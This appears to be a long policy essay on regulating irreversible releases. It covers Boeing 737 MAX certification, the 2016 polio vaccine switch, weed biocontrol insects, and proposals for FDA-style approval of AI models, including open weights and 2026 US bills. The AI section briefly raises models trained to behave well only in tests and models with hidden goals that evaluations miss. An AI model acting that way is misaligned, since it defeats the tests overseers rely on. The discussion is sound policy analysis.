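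Researchers are now applying these methods to self-driving cars. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work that makes each stage of deployment depend on evidence from the previous stage. Other researchers carry evidence from one software version to the next, assuming that the update was an improvement.

Confidence in arguments that AI models are safe also falls quickly when someone adds up the doubts. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) did so for part of an example argument that a model lacked dangerous hacking abilities, using illustrative probabilities, and found that no confidence remained.

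### How MCAS passed certification

Boeing's 737 MAX was the twelfth aircraft derived from the original 737 of 1967. The FAA approved it in March 2017 as an amendment to the earlier approval, much as FDA had approved the Fidelis lead as a supplement. The MAX had larger engines, which changed its handling when the nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the reading was wrongly high, MCAS would push the nose down when nothing was wrong.

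Boeing rated an unintended activation of the 737 MAX's MCAS software in normal flight as a "major" failure, two grades below catastrophic. The FAA prohibits designs in which a single fault can cause a catastrophic failure, but not a major one, so Boeing could rely on one sensor. The rating assumed that pilots would quickly notice and correct the problem. FAA guidance allows four seconds for this. In a simulator in late 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found mentions of the test in at least six internal Boeing documents. Boeing could find no record that it had told the FAA about it.

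The FAA also did not look closely at MCAS. At a 2013 meeting, Boeing employees worried that calling it a new function could lead to "greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to speed trim, an existing system that also moved the stabiliser. A Boeing employee whom the FAA had authorised to act for it agreed. Boeing replied to the committee that it had repeatedly told regulators about MCAS by name and had described it to them as new.

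Both accounts can be true. The FAA had invited a panel of aviation authorities from several countries to review the certification. The panel concluded that the FAA knew of MCAS but received the information in fragments, through groups that were not in contact with one another. The panel thought that if the agency's engineers had seen the full design, they would probably have required a special review. That review would probably have found that the stabiliser could overpower the pilots' other means of raising the nose.

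### Between the crashes

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A repair shop had miscalibrated the plane's angle-of-attack sensor, and the false readings triggered MCAS, flight-control software that pushed the nose down. Each time the pilots used a switch to counter MCAS, it pushed the nose down again five seconds after they released the switch.

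On 7 November the FAA ordered crews to follow a revised procedure if the stabiliser moved on its own. The order did not mention MCAS. Later that month, Boeing officials told American Airlines pilots that a software fix might take about six weeks.

In December the FAA estimated that leaving MCAS unchanged would lead to 15.4 fatal accidents over about 45 years in an expected fleet of 4,800 aircraft, according to Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019). If each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year for 25 to 45 years, the fatal accident rate would be roughly 20 to 40 times the target for a single system.

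The FAA let the MAX keep flying, relying on the new instructions to crews. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, later asked why it had not grounded the aircraft then. An FAA representative told the Washington Examiner (*‘Clear from the beginning’*) that an unsafe condition had been obvious from the start, but that such analyses often overstate the danger.

On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA's estimate of the crash rate had probably been much too low. At that rate, the fewer than 400 MAX aircraft in service had only a 1% to 2% chance of another such crash in the months between the two accidents, and the new instructions should have reduced that chance further.

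The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's steps after the crashes broadly followed its own procedures, according to HSToday. This suggests the procedures were part of the problem. A National Academies panel later made 13 recommendations for improving the FAA's method of estimating risk, although the FAA declined to discuss the December 2018 estimate with it, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

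### Grounding and redesign

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, after satellite data and wreckage linked the two crashes. China and the European Union had already grounded it. FAA (2020) lists seven problems that Boeing and its suppliers had to fix before the aircraft could return to service.

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| One faulty sensor could activate MCAS | MCAS uses both sensors |
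| MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly | It acts only once each time the sensors report a steep angle |
| Repeated commands could leave pilots unable to raise the nose | MCAS stops while pilots still have enough control |
| Pilots could not manage the failure in time | Eight new or revised procedures, with more training |
| A warning that the sensors disagreed worked only with an optional display | The warning works on every MAX |
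| A very rare computer fault could also move the stabiliser | A monitor detects the false command and shuts it down |
| A repair shop did not notice a miscalibrated sensor | Repairers make an independent final check |

Boeing and the FAA found the computer fault only while reviewing the whole system after the crashes. FAA staff spent more than 60,000 hours on the review. They ran about 50 hours of flight and simulator tests themselves and analyzed more than 4,000 hours of company tests. The agency allowed the MAX to fly again on 18 November 2020.

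Even if all 4,000 hours had passed without a failure, the earlier formula would give only an even chance of another 4,000 without one, and one aircraft flies that many in little more than a year. The case for the redesign therefore rests mainly on engineering, because safe flight no longer depends on one sensor or on pilots reacting within a few seconds.

### What certification missed and what grounding stopped

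The fault in the MAX could have been found without 10⁹ hours of testing. Daniels and Tudor point out that MCAS worked as its requirements specified. A single bad sensor triggered the failure, and a simulator session had revealed the danger more than four years before the FAA approved the aircraft. Ordinary methods would probably have caught the fault if Boeing had rated the failure as catastrophic, or if the FAA's engineers had seen the whole design. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure took this as evidence that the rules needed to be fixed.

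Grounding the 737 MAX stopped a danger that certification had missed. ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing’s 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* reports that industry officials, relying on unofficial data, put the aircraft's record at roughly two catastrophic accidents per million flights. That rate is thousands of times lower than the 10⁻² in Strigini's example, but a fleet of 400 aircraft making five flights a day each would still have about three crashes in two years. The number could have been much lower, because two accidents are too few to estimate a rate reliably and pilots now knew about MCAS. It could also have been higher, because Boeing was still delivering new aircraft.

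The FAA could ground the MAX because it knew which airlines had the aircraft and could forbid them to fly it. Parking an airliner is also much safer than removing a heart lead. But the agency already had this power after the first crash, and by its own account knew then that the aircraft was unsafe.

The ability to stop flights also makes it reasonable to begin with a small fleet. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot then stop people from using it, so the developer could gather evidence in stages only by running the model on its own machines first.

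## Polio vaccine and weed-eating insects: approved releases that cannot be taken back

The FAA could ground the 737 MAX, but nobody can recall a live vaccine virus or an insect released to eat a weed once it has multiplied. The virus can pass from a vaccinated child to other people, and the insect breeds and spreads by itself. These releases are therefore the closest precedents for publishing a model's weights. Governments have approved hundreds of them, and most seem to have gone well, but the worst recent failure came when health authorities tried to reverse one.

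### A vaccine that spreads

Poliovirus multiplies in the gut and spreads mainly through faeces. It has three types, and immunity to one gives little protection against the others. Most infected people never become seriously ill. Type 1 paralyses about 1 in 200 of the people it infects, and type 2 about 1 in 2,000 (Molodecky and Sutter, 2024, *Evaluation of the 2016 switch from tOPV to bOPV*).

There are two types of polio vaccine. The inactivated vaccine is an injection of killed virus. It protects the recipient from paralysis but does much less to stop the virus from multiplying in the gut and spreading to others. The oral vaccine contains live, weakened virus. It is cheap and easy to give, and because the weakened virus multiplies in the gut, it produces immunity there, which slows the spread of infection. Vaccinated children also pass the weakened virus on, which immunises some people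 who were never vaccinated.

The weakened virus mutates as it multiplies and can regain the ability to paralyse. Sometimes this happens within one vaccinated child or a close contact. Blake, Pons-Salort and colleagues (2018), in *Type 2 poliovirus detection after global withdrawal of trivalent oral vaccine*, put the rate of such paralysis at about 1 or 2 per million people vaccinated. The virus can also regain its strength while passing from person to person. These chains of infection soon die out where most people are immune, but where few are, a chain can last long enough for the virus to become as dangerous as the wild one and cause an outbreak. Blake and colleagues estimate about one such outbreak per 500 million people vaccinated.

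The oral polio vaccine has prevented far more cases of polio than it has directly caused. According to *OPV Cessation*, by the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), a partnership that includes the World Health Organization (WHO), nearly three billion children received the vaccine over ten years, preventing more than 16 million cases. At 1 or 2 cases per million, the vaccine would have directly paralysed 3,000 to 6,000 of those children. That is roughly 2,700 to 5,300 cases prevented for each one directly caused.

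No trial could have measured the risk of an outbreak in advance. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate of 1 in 500 million would take 1.5 billion vaccinated people without an outbreak. The 1 in 500 million rate is also an average over places with very different risks, and nearly all the risk is in places with low vaccination coverage.

### Why health authorities withdrew type 2

The last natural case of wild type 2 polio occurred in India in 1999. After that, the type 2 strain in the vaccine protected children only against viruses that had come from the vaccine. GPEI estimated that the strain was still directly paralysing about 200 people a year. Outbreaks of vaccine-derived type 2 virus paralysed another 318 between January 2010 and April 2016, or about 50 a year.

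Stopping its use also carried a risk, because children born afterwards would have no gut immunity to type 2, and any type 2 virus that survived could spread among them. WHO's advisers wanted every country to stop at almost the same time, because a country that continued could export the virus to neighbours that had stopped. *Implementing the Synchronized Global Switch from Trivalent to Bivalent Oral Polio Vaccines* (Ramirez Gonzalez, Farrell and colleagues, 2017) describes how 155 countries and territories replaced the three-type vaccine with one that contained only types 1 and 3. Nearly all did so between 17 April and 1 May 2016, and Egypt finished on 12 May.

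The switch could go ahead only if no vaccine-derived type 2 virus anywhere in the world had been circulating for six months or more. Surveillance suggested there was none, and in October 2015 WHO's advisers confirmed the date of the switch. But Molodecky and Sutter found that at least three outbreaks were under way unnoticed, in Somalia, Syria and the Philippines.

Such outbreaks are easy to miss. If type 2 paralyses 1 in 2,000 of the people it infects, an outbreak of 1,000 infections has about a 60% chance of paralysing nobody. *Update on Vaccine-Derived Poliovirus Outbreaks* (Alleman, Jorba and colleagues, 2020) reports that the virus first detected in the Philippines in 2019 differed from the vaccine strain by at least 6.8% in the stretch of genes that laboratories compare. That stretch changes by about 1% a year, so the virus had probably been spreading since about 2012.

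Health authorities also went ahead without meeting another of their conditions. Every country was supposed to add at least one dose of the inactivated vaccine to its routine schedule, to give children some protection from paralysis. GPEI had secured only about half the supply it needed, so twenty countries that it considered lower-risk had to wait, and some of them later had large outbreaks.

Also, no one could confirm that health workers had destroyed all the old vaccine. *Monitoring and Validation of the Global Replacement of tOPV with bOPV* (Farrell, Hampton and colleagues, 2017) reports that inspectors visited 143,050 of 595,401 health facilities, or 24%, against a target of 10%, and found leftover vials in 58 countries. According to a model in *Implementation of coordinated global serotype 2 oral poliovirus vaccine cessation* (Duintjer Tebbens, Hampton and Thompson, 2016), a vaccination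 campaign nine months after the switch could start an outbreak in the most vulnerable populations if just 0.5% of young children received the old vaccine by mistake.

### The forecast and the outcome

Planners expected about three outbreaks in the first year and fewer each year after that. According to Alleman and colleagues, forecasts showed the number approaching zero after four years, assuming health workers would quickly stop any outbreak.

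Early results seemed to support this. Blake and colleagues found that the share of stool samples containing the type 2 vaccine strain fell from 3.9% to 0.16% within two months of the switch. By August 2017, five outbreaks had paralysed 36 people, 27 of them in Syria. They saw these results as support for the strategy but warned that the remaining outbreaks had to be stopped soon. GPEI published an article titled *Study shows “the switch” was a success*.

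Molodecky and Sutter give the later figures, counting years from May 2016.

| Year after the switch | People paralysed in type 2 outbreaks | Countries with cases |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 84 | 7 |
| 4 | 544 | 21 |
| 5 | more than 1,000 | 24 |
| 6 | 758 | 20 |
| 7 | 601 | 20 |

GPEI commissioned Molodecky and Sutter, who were not on its staff, to evaluate the switch, and CDC paid for the evaluation. They concluded that "the switch was a failure". By spring 2024, outbreaks had paralysed more than 3,300 children in 43 countries, and GPEI had spent more than $1.8 billion responding to them. Neither evaluator was a hostile critic, since both had co-written Blake's hopeful 2018 paper. GPEI accepted their findings about how it had prepared for the switch and responded afterwards.

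The count of 3,300 leaves out the direct cases that the switch prevented. There were about 200 of these a year before the switch, so eight years without routine use of the strain would have prevented up to 1,600. Outbreaks at the earlier rate of 50 cases a year would have paralysed about 400 people over the same period. On these figures, the switch led to about 2,900 extra outbreak cases and a net increase of at least 1,300 cases. The increase due to the switch would be smaller if outbreaks had been going to become more common anyway, which Molodecky and Sutter think likely because countries were running fewer preventive campaigns. Even so, the switch seems to have increased the number of people paralysed by type 2 polio, which it was meant to end.

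The outbreaks have not ended. GPEI has said that cases fell by about 60% between the 2020 peak and 2023 and were still falling in 2024, but *Progress toward poliomyelitis eradication* reports 449 type 2 cases for the whole of 2024, up from 395 in 2023. That would bring the total since the switch to about 3,600. More recently, Paul (2026), in *Africa moves closer to polio-free future as detections fall 33%, WHO says*, reports a one-third drop in detections in Africa and 183 cases there so far in 2026. The current target, according to WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fifth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), is to stop type 2 outbreaks by 2028, eight years after they were forecast to approach zero.

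### Emergency doses that started new outbreaks

To stop a type 2 outbreak, health workers needed a vaccine that produces gut immunity, and in 2016 the only one was the live type 2 strain they had just withdrawn. GPEI kept a stockpile of it for emergencies. A campaign that reached nearly every child ended the outbreak, but if it missed many, the vaccine virus could spread among them and start another. Vaccinated children could also carry the virus out of the campaign area, to places where nobody born since the switch was immune. Each emergency dose became riskier as the number of children without immunity grew.

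After the switch, Pakistan and Syria used large campaigns to stop their first outbreaks quickly, but the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Nigeria did not. By 2024 the Congo had recorded 26 type 2 outbreaks, 22 of which began with live vaccine used inside the country. All 14 of Nigeria's outbreaks began the same way. One Nigerian strain from July 2020 later paralysed more than 760 people in 15 countries, and in late 2024 laboratories found its descendants in sewage in five European countries.

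The stockpile was too small for this. GPEI had planned for 750 million doses but settled on 519 million, based on a forecast of a few short outbreaks. Manufacturers had stopped making the strain because, after the switch, anyone who kept type 2 virus had to follow strict containment rules. As supplies ran down, GPEI halved the recommended number of vaccination rounds and the number of children in each. In the fourth year, cases rose more than sixfold, but GPEI used around 110 million doses, about as many as in the third. Some countries then delayed their campaigns further to wait for a safer vaccine.

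Molodecky and Sutter blame the failure mainly on this weak response and on leaders who were slow to recognise how serious the problem had become. Leftover vaccine seems to have mattered less, although a draft annex from GPEI (2024) had called it key to the overall failure. The final evaluation found that nearly all new outbreaks began in or near places where health workers had deliberately used the live strain. The most likely exception is an outbreak that began in Pakistan in 2019 and led to more than 500 cases there and in Afghanistan.

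Planners came close in forecasting how many outbreaks would begin with vaccine from before the switch, but they badly misjudged how well health workers would contain them. They had set no benchmark for failure, so nothing forced a formal review in the second or third year, when the outbreaks were still small. By the time the scale of the outbreaks was obvious, GPEI could not easily reverse the switch, because the containment rules made it hard to bring the old vaccine back.

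One precaution that worked was the inactivated vaccine, which made those who received it much less vulnerable, although it could not remove the virus from circulation. Egypt had given this vaccine to more than 95% of its children. When type 2 virus circulated there for about two years from 2020, laboratories found it in sewage across the country, but it paralysed nobody. In the Congo, where coverage was as low as 38%, the virus paralysed more than 700 people.

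### The stabilised replacement

The safer vaccine that countries were waiting for was nOPV2 (novel oral polio vaccine type 2). Its designers altered the genes of the type 2 strain to make it less likely to regain the ability to paralyse. GPEI began using it in March 2021 under WHO's emergency listing procedure, which lets countries use a product in a health emergency before it is fully licensed. Trials could show that the new strain produced immunity and that virus from vaccinated people was genetically more stable, but not how often the vaccine would start an outbreak.

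By May 2024 investigators had traced at least 15 outbreaks in 10 countries, with 94 cases, to nOPV2. GPEI puts total use at more than 1.2 billion doses, so this is very roughly one outbreak per 80 million doses. That rate is higher than the old estimate of one per 500 million people vaccinated, but the old estimate covered the whole world, whereas health workers use nOPV2 mostly where type 2 immunity is low and the virus is already spreading.

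It is fairer to compare nOPV2 with the older emergency vaccine. Alleman and colleagues counted 18 new type 2 outbreaks in the eight months to February 2020, when GPEI was using about 110 million doses a year. That is about one outbreak per 4 million doses. Some of the 18 may have come from leftover vials, and some outbreaks that nOPV2 started may still be undetected. But these probably can't explain a twentyfold difference, so nOPV2 does seem much safer per dose.

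nOPV2 has not solved the larger problem of stopping existing outbreaks. Biya, Manu and colleagues (2023), in *House-to-House Campaign Administration of Inactivated Poliovirus Vaccine*, report that the virus was still spreading in the Nigerian state of Sokoto after eight nOPV2 campaigns. *Update on Vaccine-Derived Poliovirus Outbreaks* describes manufacturing delays that restricted the vaccine's supply in early 2024. The new vaccine makes future releases safer, but it can counter descendants of the old one only where health workers manage to reach the children.

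### Testing an insect before release

Many weeds spread unchecked because they arrived from another continent without the insects that ate them there. In biological control, scientists bring in one of those insects and release it. If the insect establishes itself, it can keep the weed under control for decades at little further cost, but nobody can expect to remove it.

Researchers first collect the insect in its native range and breed it in quarantine, partly to get rid of parasites and diseases. Then they test what it will eat. A country may have thousands of native plants and crops, too many to test, so they choose a few dozen by how closely they are related to the weed. Wapshere (1974) set out this approach in *A Strategy for Evaluating the Safety of Organisms for Biological Weed Control*. Testing starts with the weed's nearest relatives and moves outward to other genera and families.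 Specialised insects usually recognise their food by chemicals that related plants share, so an insect that rejects the weed's close relatives is unlikely to eat distant ones. Researchers also test important crops and rare native plants.

In a no-choice test, the insect gets only one kind of plant and must eat it or starve. In a choice test, it also gets the weed. No-choice tests can exaggerate the danger, because a starving insect may nibble a plant it would ignore outdoors, but choice tests can miss a real danger. When researchers in New Zealand tested a beetle that eats the seeds of broom, an invasive shrub, they offered it broom alongside other plants, and it laid its eggs on the broom. After its release, it also attacked tree lucerne, which produces pods earlier in the year, before broom pods are available. Tree lucerne is also an introduced plant, so the mistake did little harm.

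In the United States, the Department of Agriculture issues release permits. An advisory group from several federal agencies reviews the list of test plants and later the results, and the department consults the Fish and Wildlife Service about endangered species. New Zealand's criteria are in the Hazardous Substances and New Organisms Act 1996. The Environmental Protection Authority, which now decides applications, must refuse any organism that is likely to significantly displace a native species within its natural habitat, or to significantly harm natural habitats or human health. If the organism passes, the authority weighs its benefits against the remaining risks.

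The Act also requires the authority to consider how easily people could eradicate the organism if it formed an undesirable population. For a weed-eating insect, eradication is rarely realistic and a self-sustaining population is the purpose of the release, so the authority has to assume that the insect will stay. Even so, the legal test is whether significant harm is likely, and the law does not require proof that the insect will never eat a native plant.

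### The record of released insects

Suckling and Sforza (2014), in *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, reviewed 512 insects and other organisms released against weeds around the world. They found records of 43 attacking a total of 140 non-target plants. About 92% of these effects were minimal or minor, with no known lasting damage to the plant's population. More than 99% of the organisms had no known significant effect on any non-target plant.

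The failure rate of just under 1% counts only known failures, and few programmes have paid for systematic surveys of other plants after a release. If researchers had looked properly at only a quarter of the 512, the rate among those they checked could be nearly 4%. Suckling and Sforza acknowledge that people may have overlooked some effects, but argue that somebody would probably have noticed an insect that was suppressing a whole plant population. That argument is convincing for a conspicuous cactus but less so for a rare herb that few botanists visit.

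There is better evidence that researchers test the right plants. They now start with close relatives of the target weed, and past harm fell almost entirely on such plants. Pemberton (2000), in *Predictable Risk to Native Plants in Weed Biological Control*, examined 117 organisms established in Hawaii, the continental United States and the Caribbean. Fifteen of them used a total of 41 native plants, of which 36 belonged to the same genus as the target weed and 4 to closely allied genera. Only one organism used a native plant unrelated to its target.

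The two worst cases in Suckling and Sforza's review fit this pattern. In one, entomologists released a European weevil in North America in the late 1960s to control invasive thistles. Tests had suggested that it could live on native thistles, but few people then thought native thistles worth protecting. Louda and colleagues (1997) found in *Ecological Effects of an Insect Introduced for the Biological Control of Weeds* that the weevil was damaging 16% to 77% of the flowerheads on native thistles.

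The other is the cactus moth, whose caterpillars eat prickly pear. It succeeded in Australia, which has no native prickly pears. The plants had overrun about 24 million hectares, and most of that land was usable again within a decade of the moth's release in 1926. In 1957 authorities released the moth on the Caribbean island of Nevis, where native prickly pears had become a nuisance on grazing land. By 1989 it had reached Florida, perhaps with imported ornamental plants, and it has since spread as far as Texas. It attacks native cacti, including rare ones, and threatens Mexico, which has dozens of native prickly pear species and grows the plants for food and fodder. Mexico eradicated the moth from two small islands after finding it there in 2006, by destroying infested plants and releasing sterile moths, but nobody has eradicated it from the American mainland.

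Feeding tests on plants also miss harms that don't come from eating plants. Biologists released gall flies in North America to control knapweed, an invasive relative of the thistles. The flies kept to knapweed but did not control it well, so their larvae became plentiful winter food for deer mice. Pearson and Callaway found more mice where the flies were common, and more mice that had been infected with hantavirus, which can kill people (*Biological Control Agents Elevate Hantavirus by Subsidizing Deer Mouse Populations*, 2006).

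### What justified releases without recall

The strongest reason for these approvals was that waiting also did irreversible harm. In 1988 there were more than 350,000 cases of polio a year. Weeds, like insects, spread and are hard to remove, so refusing to release an insect often means accepting a larger permanent change to the landscape. The choice was easier still for nOPV2, because the alternative in an outbreak was an older live strain that was clearly worse. The case for releasing the cactus moth on Nevis was much weaker, because the benefit was better grazing on a small island and the possible harm extended to a continent.

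Approvers could also list most of the harms they feared and test for them. With the polio vaccine, they feared that the virus would regain its ability to paralyse and spread, which laboratories can track in its genes. With an insect, the main concern is which plants it might eat, and it cannot hide its appetite during a test. Neither list was complete, as the deer mice showed. But most of the damage that the thistle weevil and the cactus moth did was of a kind that approvers could have predicted and had chosen to ignore.

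Long experience with similar releases helped because it let people check the tests against what happened later. Pemberton could do this with 117 organisms, and a regulator considering the next insect can rely on the result. The people who approved the first releases had no such record, and much of it comes from releases they made on evidence that regulators would now reject. Some of those releases, including the cactus moth and the thistle weevil, did harm.

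The 2016 switch had all three of these advantages and still failed, because its planners counted on being able to contain whatever went wrong. GPEI still has to withdraw types 1 and 3 after it eradicates the wild virus, and a similar failure with type 1 could be worse because that type paralyses ten times as many of the people it infects as type 2 does. Molodecky and Sutter want GPEI to show beforehand that it can end outbreaks within six months of classifying them as persistent. They also want it to define failure in advance, review progress every three months and keep vaccine factories running so that it could reverse the decision.

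They also suggest withdrawing the vaccine region by region, starting where the risk is lowest. The planners of the 2016 switch had rejected a staggered withdrawal because countries still using the live vaccine could export virus to those that had stopped. Egypt's experience, however, suggests that this danger is tolerable where nearly every child has had the inactivated vaccine. Starting with such countries would give GPEI a chance to find mistakes where an escaped virus would paralyse few people.

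## Proposals to approve AI models as drugs are approved

The US Congress has passed no law requiring official approval before a developer publishes an AI model's weights. Since 2023, several organisations and researchers have proposed filling this gap with something like the FDA. They borrow different parts of the FDA's practice, some of which work only if a regulator can still act after release.

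### What the proposals borrow

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) follows FDA practice closely. The institute, a British research body, interviewed 20 experts and compared foundation models, which can do many general tasks, with the FDA's highest-risk category of medical device. It concluded that the models are at least as complex as those devices, more novel and potentially just as dangerous. It recommends requiring approval before a model reaches the market, with independent audits and the burden of proof on the developer. Products that use the model in high-risk fields might need separate approval.

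The institute also tries to apply recall to AI. Regulators could require developers and hosting sites, such as GitHub and Hugging Face, to restrict or retire a model that turned out to be harmful. Hosts would also tell regulators about harmful models they could not take down. For an open-weight model, a recall would deter only casual users.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group, argues in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) that the FDA is most powerful just before a drug goes on sale, because the company can't sell the drug until the FDA agrees. That power falls sharply once people are using the drug. AI Now also values the knowledge that approval creates, since drug companies studied how their products worked largely because the FDA demanded evidence. The report takes no position on whether the United States needs a new agency.

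However, AI Now thinks this approach suits finished applications much better than the general models behind them. An agency can check whether a program that reads chest X-rays finds tumours, but it can't list in advance everything that might go wrong with a model that people use for thousands of purposes. For general models, AI Now suggests learning from how financial regulators handle risks to the whole banking system. This advice is hard to apply to open weights, because a developer publishes them before most of the applications exist. An agency that reviewed only applications would start after the weights had been published and could no longer be recalled.

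*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes two approvals, one before training and one before deployment, modeled mainly on the FAA's certification of new aircraft types. A developer would need permission to train any model that used more than a set amount of computing power. To get it, the developer would have to describe the model, estimate how capable it would be at each stage, and show that its own security was adequate. During training, the regulator would write a list of requirements and the developer would plan experiments to test each one. If the finished model met them all, the regulator would issue a card stating how the developer could deploy it and which safety measures had to continue.

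One purpose of the gate before training is to prevent theft. *Certified Safe* argues that a thief who gets the weights is in the same position as someone who trained the model, without having spent hundreds of millions of dollars. The same is true of anyone who downloads published weights, and the conditions on a deployment card would be very hard to enforce against them. The paper also names writing a complete list of requirements as one of its main unsolved problems. A product can satisfy an incomplete list and still be dangerous, as the 737 MAX was even though its MCAS software worked as specified.

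Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, discussed the idea in a podcast on 6 October 2026. Shibu (2026), in *He Helped Create Modern AI*, reported that he wants an FDA-style approval system. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), Hinton said that a company can't sell a new drug until it has convinced the FDA, which takes work costing about a billion dollars, and he thought AI should face at least that requirement. According to another Chinese account, Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), he had recently heard the idea at a closed briefing for US senators and thought only a year or two might remain to prepare.

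Hinton would therefore apply the FDA's burden of proof to AI models. In IT之家's report, he did not say what evidence would be enough or whether a published model should meet a higher standard than a hosted one.

### Tests plus a veto

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether such a system could work. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, has also written a history of the FDA. He and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator both requires a firm to run tests and uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead.

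Many other rules grant only one of these powers. A 2023 American executive order required developers to report certain test results to the government, but did not let the government refuse a release. A city that limits the number of taxis controls who may enter the market, but does not require anyone to run an experiment.

The combination makes firms test more and follow the regulator's methods more closely. Left alone, a firm would stop testing once it was satisfied, but the regulator probably has a higher standard. Drug companies also earn more from new products than from old ones, so they have a strong reason to keep the FDA's trust. Large AI developers release new models often, so a regulator could probably gain similar influence over them. It would have less influence over a small group that planned to publish one model and then disband.

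Carpenter and Ezell also point out that the FDA can remove a drug from the market, which makes its approval reversible in practice. A regulator of open-weight models could require tests and block a release, but could not reverse an approval once the weights were out.

### Where frontier AI fits and where it does not

According to Carpenter and Ezell, drug approval works because several conditions hold. They compare each condition with the situation in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models.

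**An identifiable product.** A drug is a particular molecule, so researchers can pool results from thousands of patients who took it. An AI model changes whenever someone trains it further or connects it to new software, and these changes can make it more dangerous. It is unclear how large a change should require a new approval, or how far test results for one version apply to the next. Carpenter and Ezell describe a case in which the regulator has full information about the original model but never sees the modified one, which would be normal for a published model.

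The FDA knows which company is responsible for each drug. The leading AI developers are also well known, and the high cost of training may keep their number small. But more efficient methods could let smaller organisations build capable models, or improve existing ones cheaply. The companies that deploy a model often did not train it, and may lack the expertise and information to test it well. Carpenter and Ezell think it would be especially hard to verify that these companies were following the rules if the weights were public.

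Drug trials can test for known harms and estimate their probabilities. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, so researchers have developed standard ways to measure liver damage and estimate how likely a drug is to cause it. Trials are also large enough for ordinary statistics. For AI, nobody knows whether useful probabilities exist for the most serious harms, and there may be harms that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, with bank stress tests, which regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis without including a severe enough fall in house prices. Training might also teach a model to behave well only in tests.

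Drug trials are easier for outsiders to observe than most AI tests. The FDA has to know about a drug before researchers try it on people, and hospitals, funders and outside scientists also see the trials. Even so, companies often don't finish the follow-up studies they owe after approval. AI developers run most of their tests privately and document them inconsistently. In banking, American government agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022.

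**Observable development.** A company would struggle to sell a secret drug, because insurers pay only for treatments they recognise. Training a frontier model takes a large data centre, so companies that supply the computing power could notice an unreported project. They would be less likely to notice a smaller project or one in another country. Publishing weights is much easier to observe than training a model or using it internally, but people may already have copies by the time a regulator notices.

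Development also carries more risk for AI than for drugs. A drug that fails its trials goes unused, and nobody is likely to steal it. An AI model that fails its tests still works, so a thief could use it, as could the company internally. This supports *Certified Safe*'s gate before training, although a regulator at that stage would have very little evidence about what the model's goals will be.

Carpenter and Ezell consider the two greatest of these problems to be enforcing the rules and the poor match between AI evaluation and drug trials, which have large samples and well-defined harms. The second problem seems more serious when a model may have hidden goals, because better inspection could show that a developer had run every required test, but not that the tests could detect such goals.

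Carpenter and Ezell say their analysis should not be read as "an impossibility result". The conditions for drug approval developed slowly. Under a 1906 law, the American government could remove a dangerous drug only after it was on sale. In 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine that it had checked for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity. According to *Certified Safe*, the medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people before inspectors collected the last of it. Congress required evidence of safety before sale in 1938, and evidence of effectiveness in 1962.

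AI regulation might develop in the same way, with reporting rules and shared testing methods coming before a veto. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge a weakness in this approach: the worst harms may be hard to recover from. In 1937, by contrast, inspectors could still collect the remaining medicine.

### American policy in late 2026

Three bills in Congress would let the government block dangerous AI models, and one closely resembles drug approval. None has become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models and would leave stronger state laws in place.

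| Bill | Form in early December 2026 | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Bill from Senator Adam Schiff | A developer needs approval before it releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators work inside AI companies, and developers are liable for unintended actions by their models that harm others |
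| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill from Representative Lori Trahan | It sets no binding federal safety standards |

The MONITOR Act fits Carpenter and Ezell's definition best because it combines mandatory evaluation with a veto. It also developed quickly. In September, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) was praising the more modest idea of independent monitors inside AI companies.

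The SAFE AI Act would go further in making development observable, because evaluators inside a company could see its unannounced models and tests. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), and the discussion draft followed about two weeks later. Most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

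Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, with Trahan among its cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that depend on the developer's size, including independent audits and reports of serious incidents. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported the bill, the July version would have let the government suspend a model's development or deployment, and would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure. The bill has since been revised and does not override stronger state laws.

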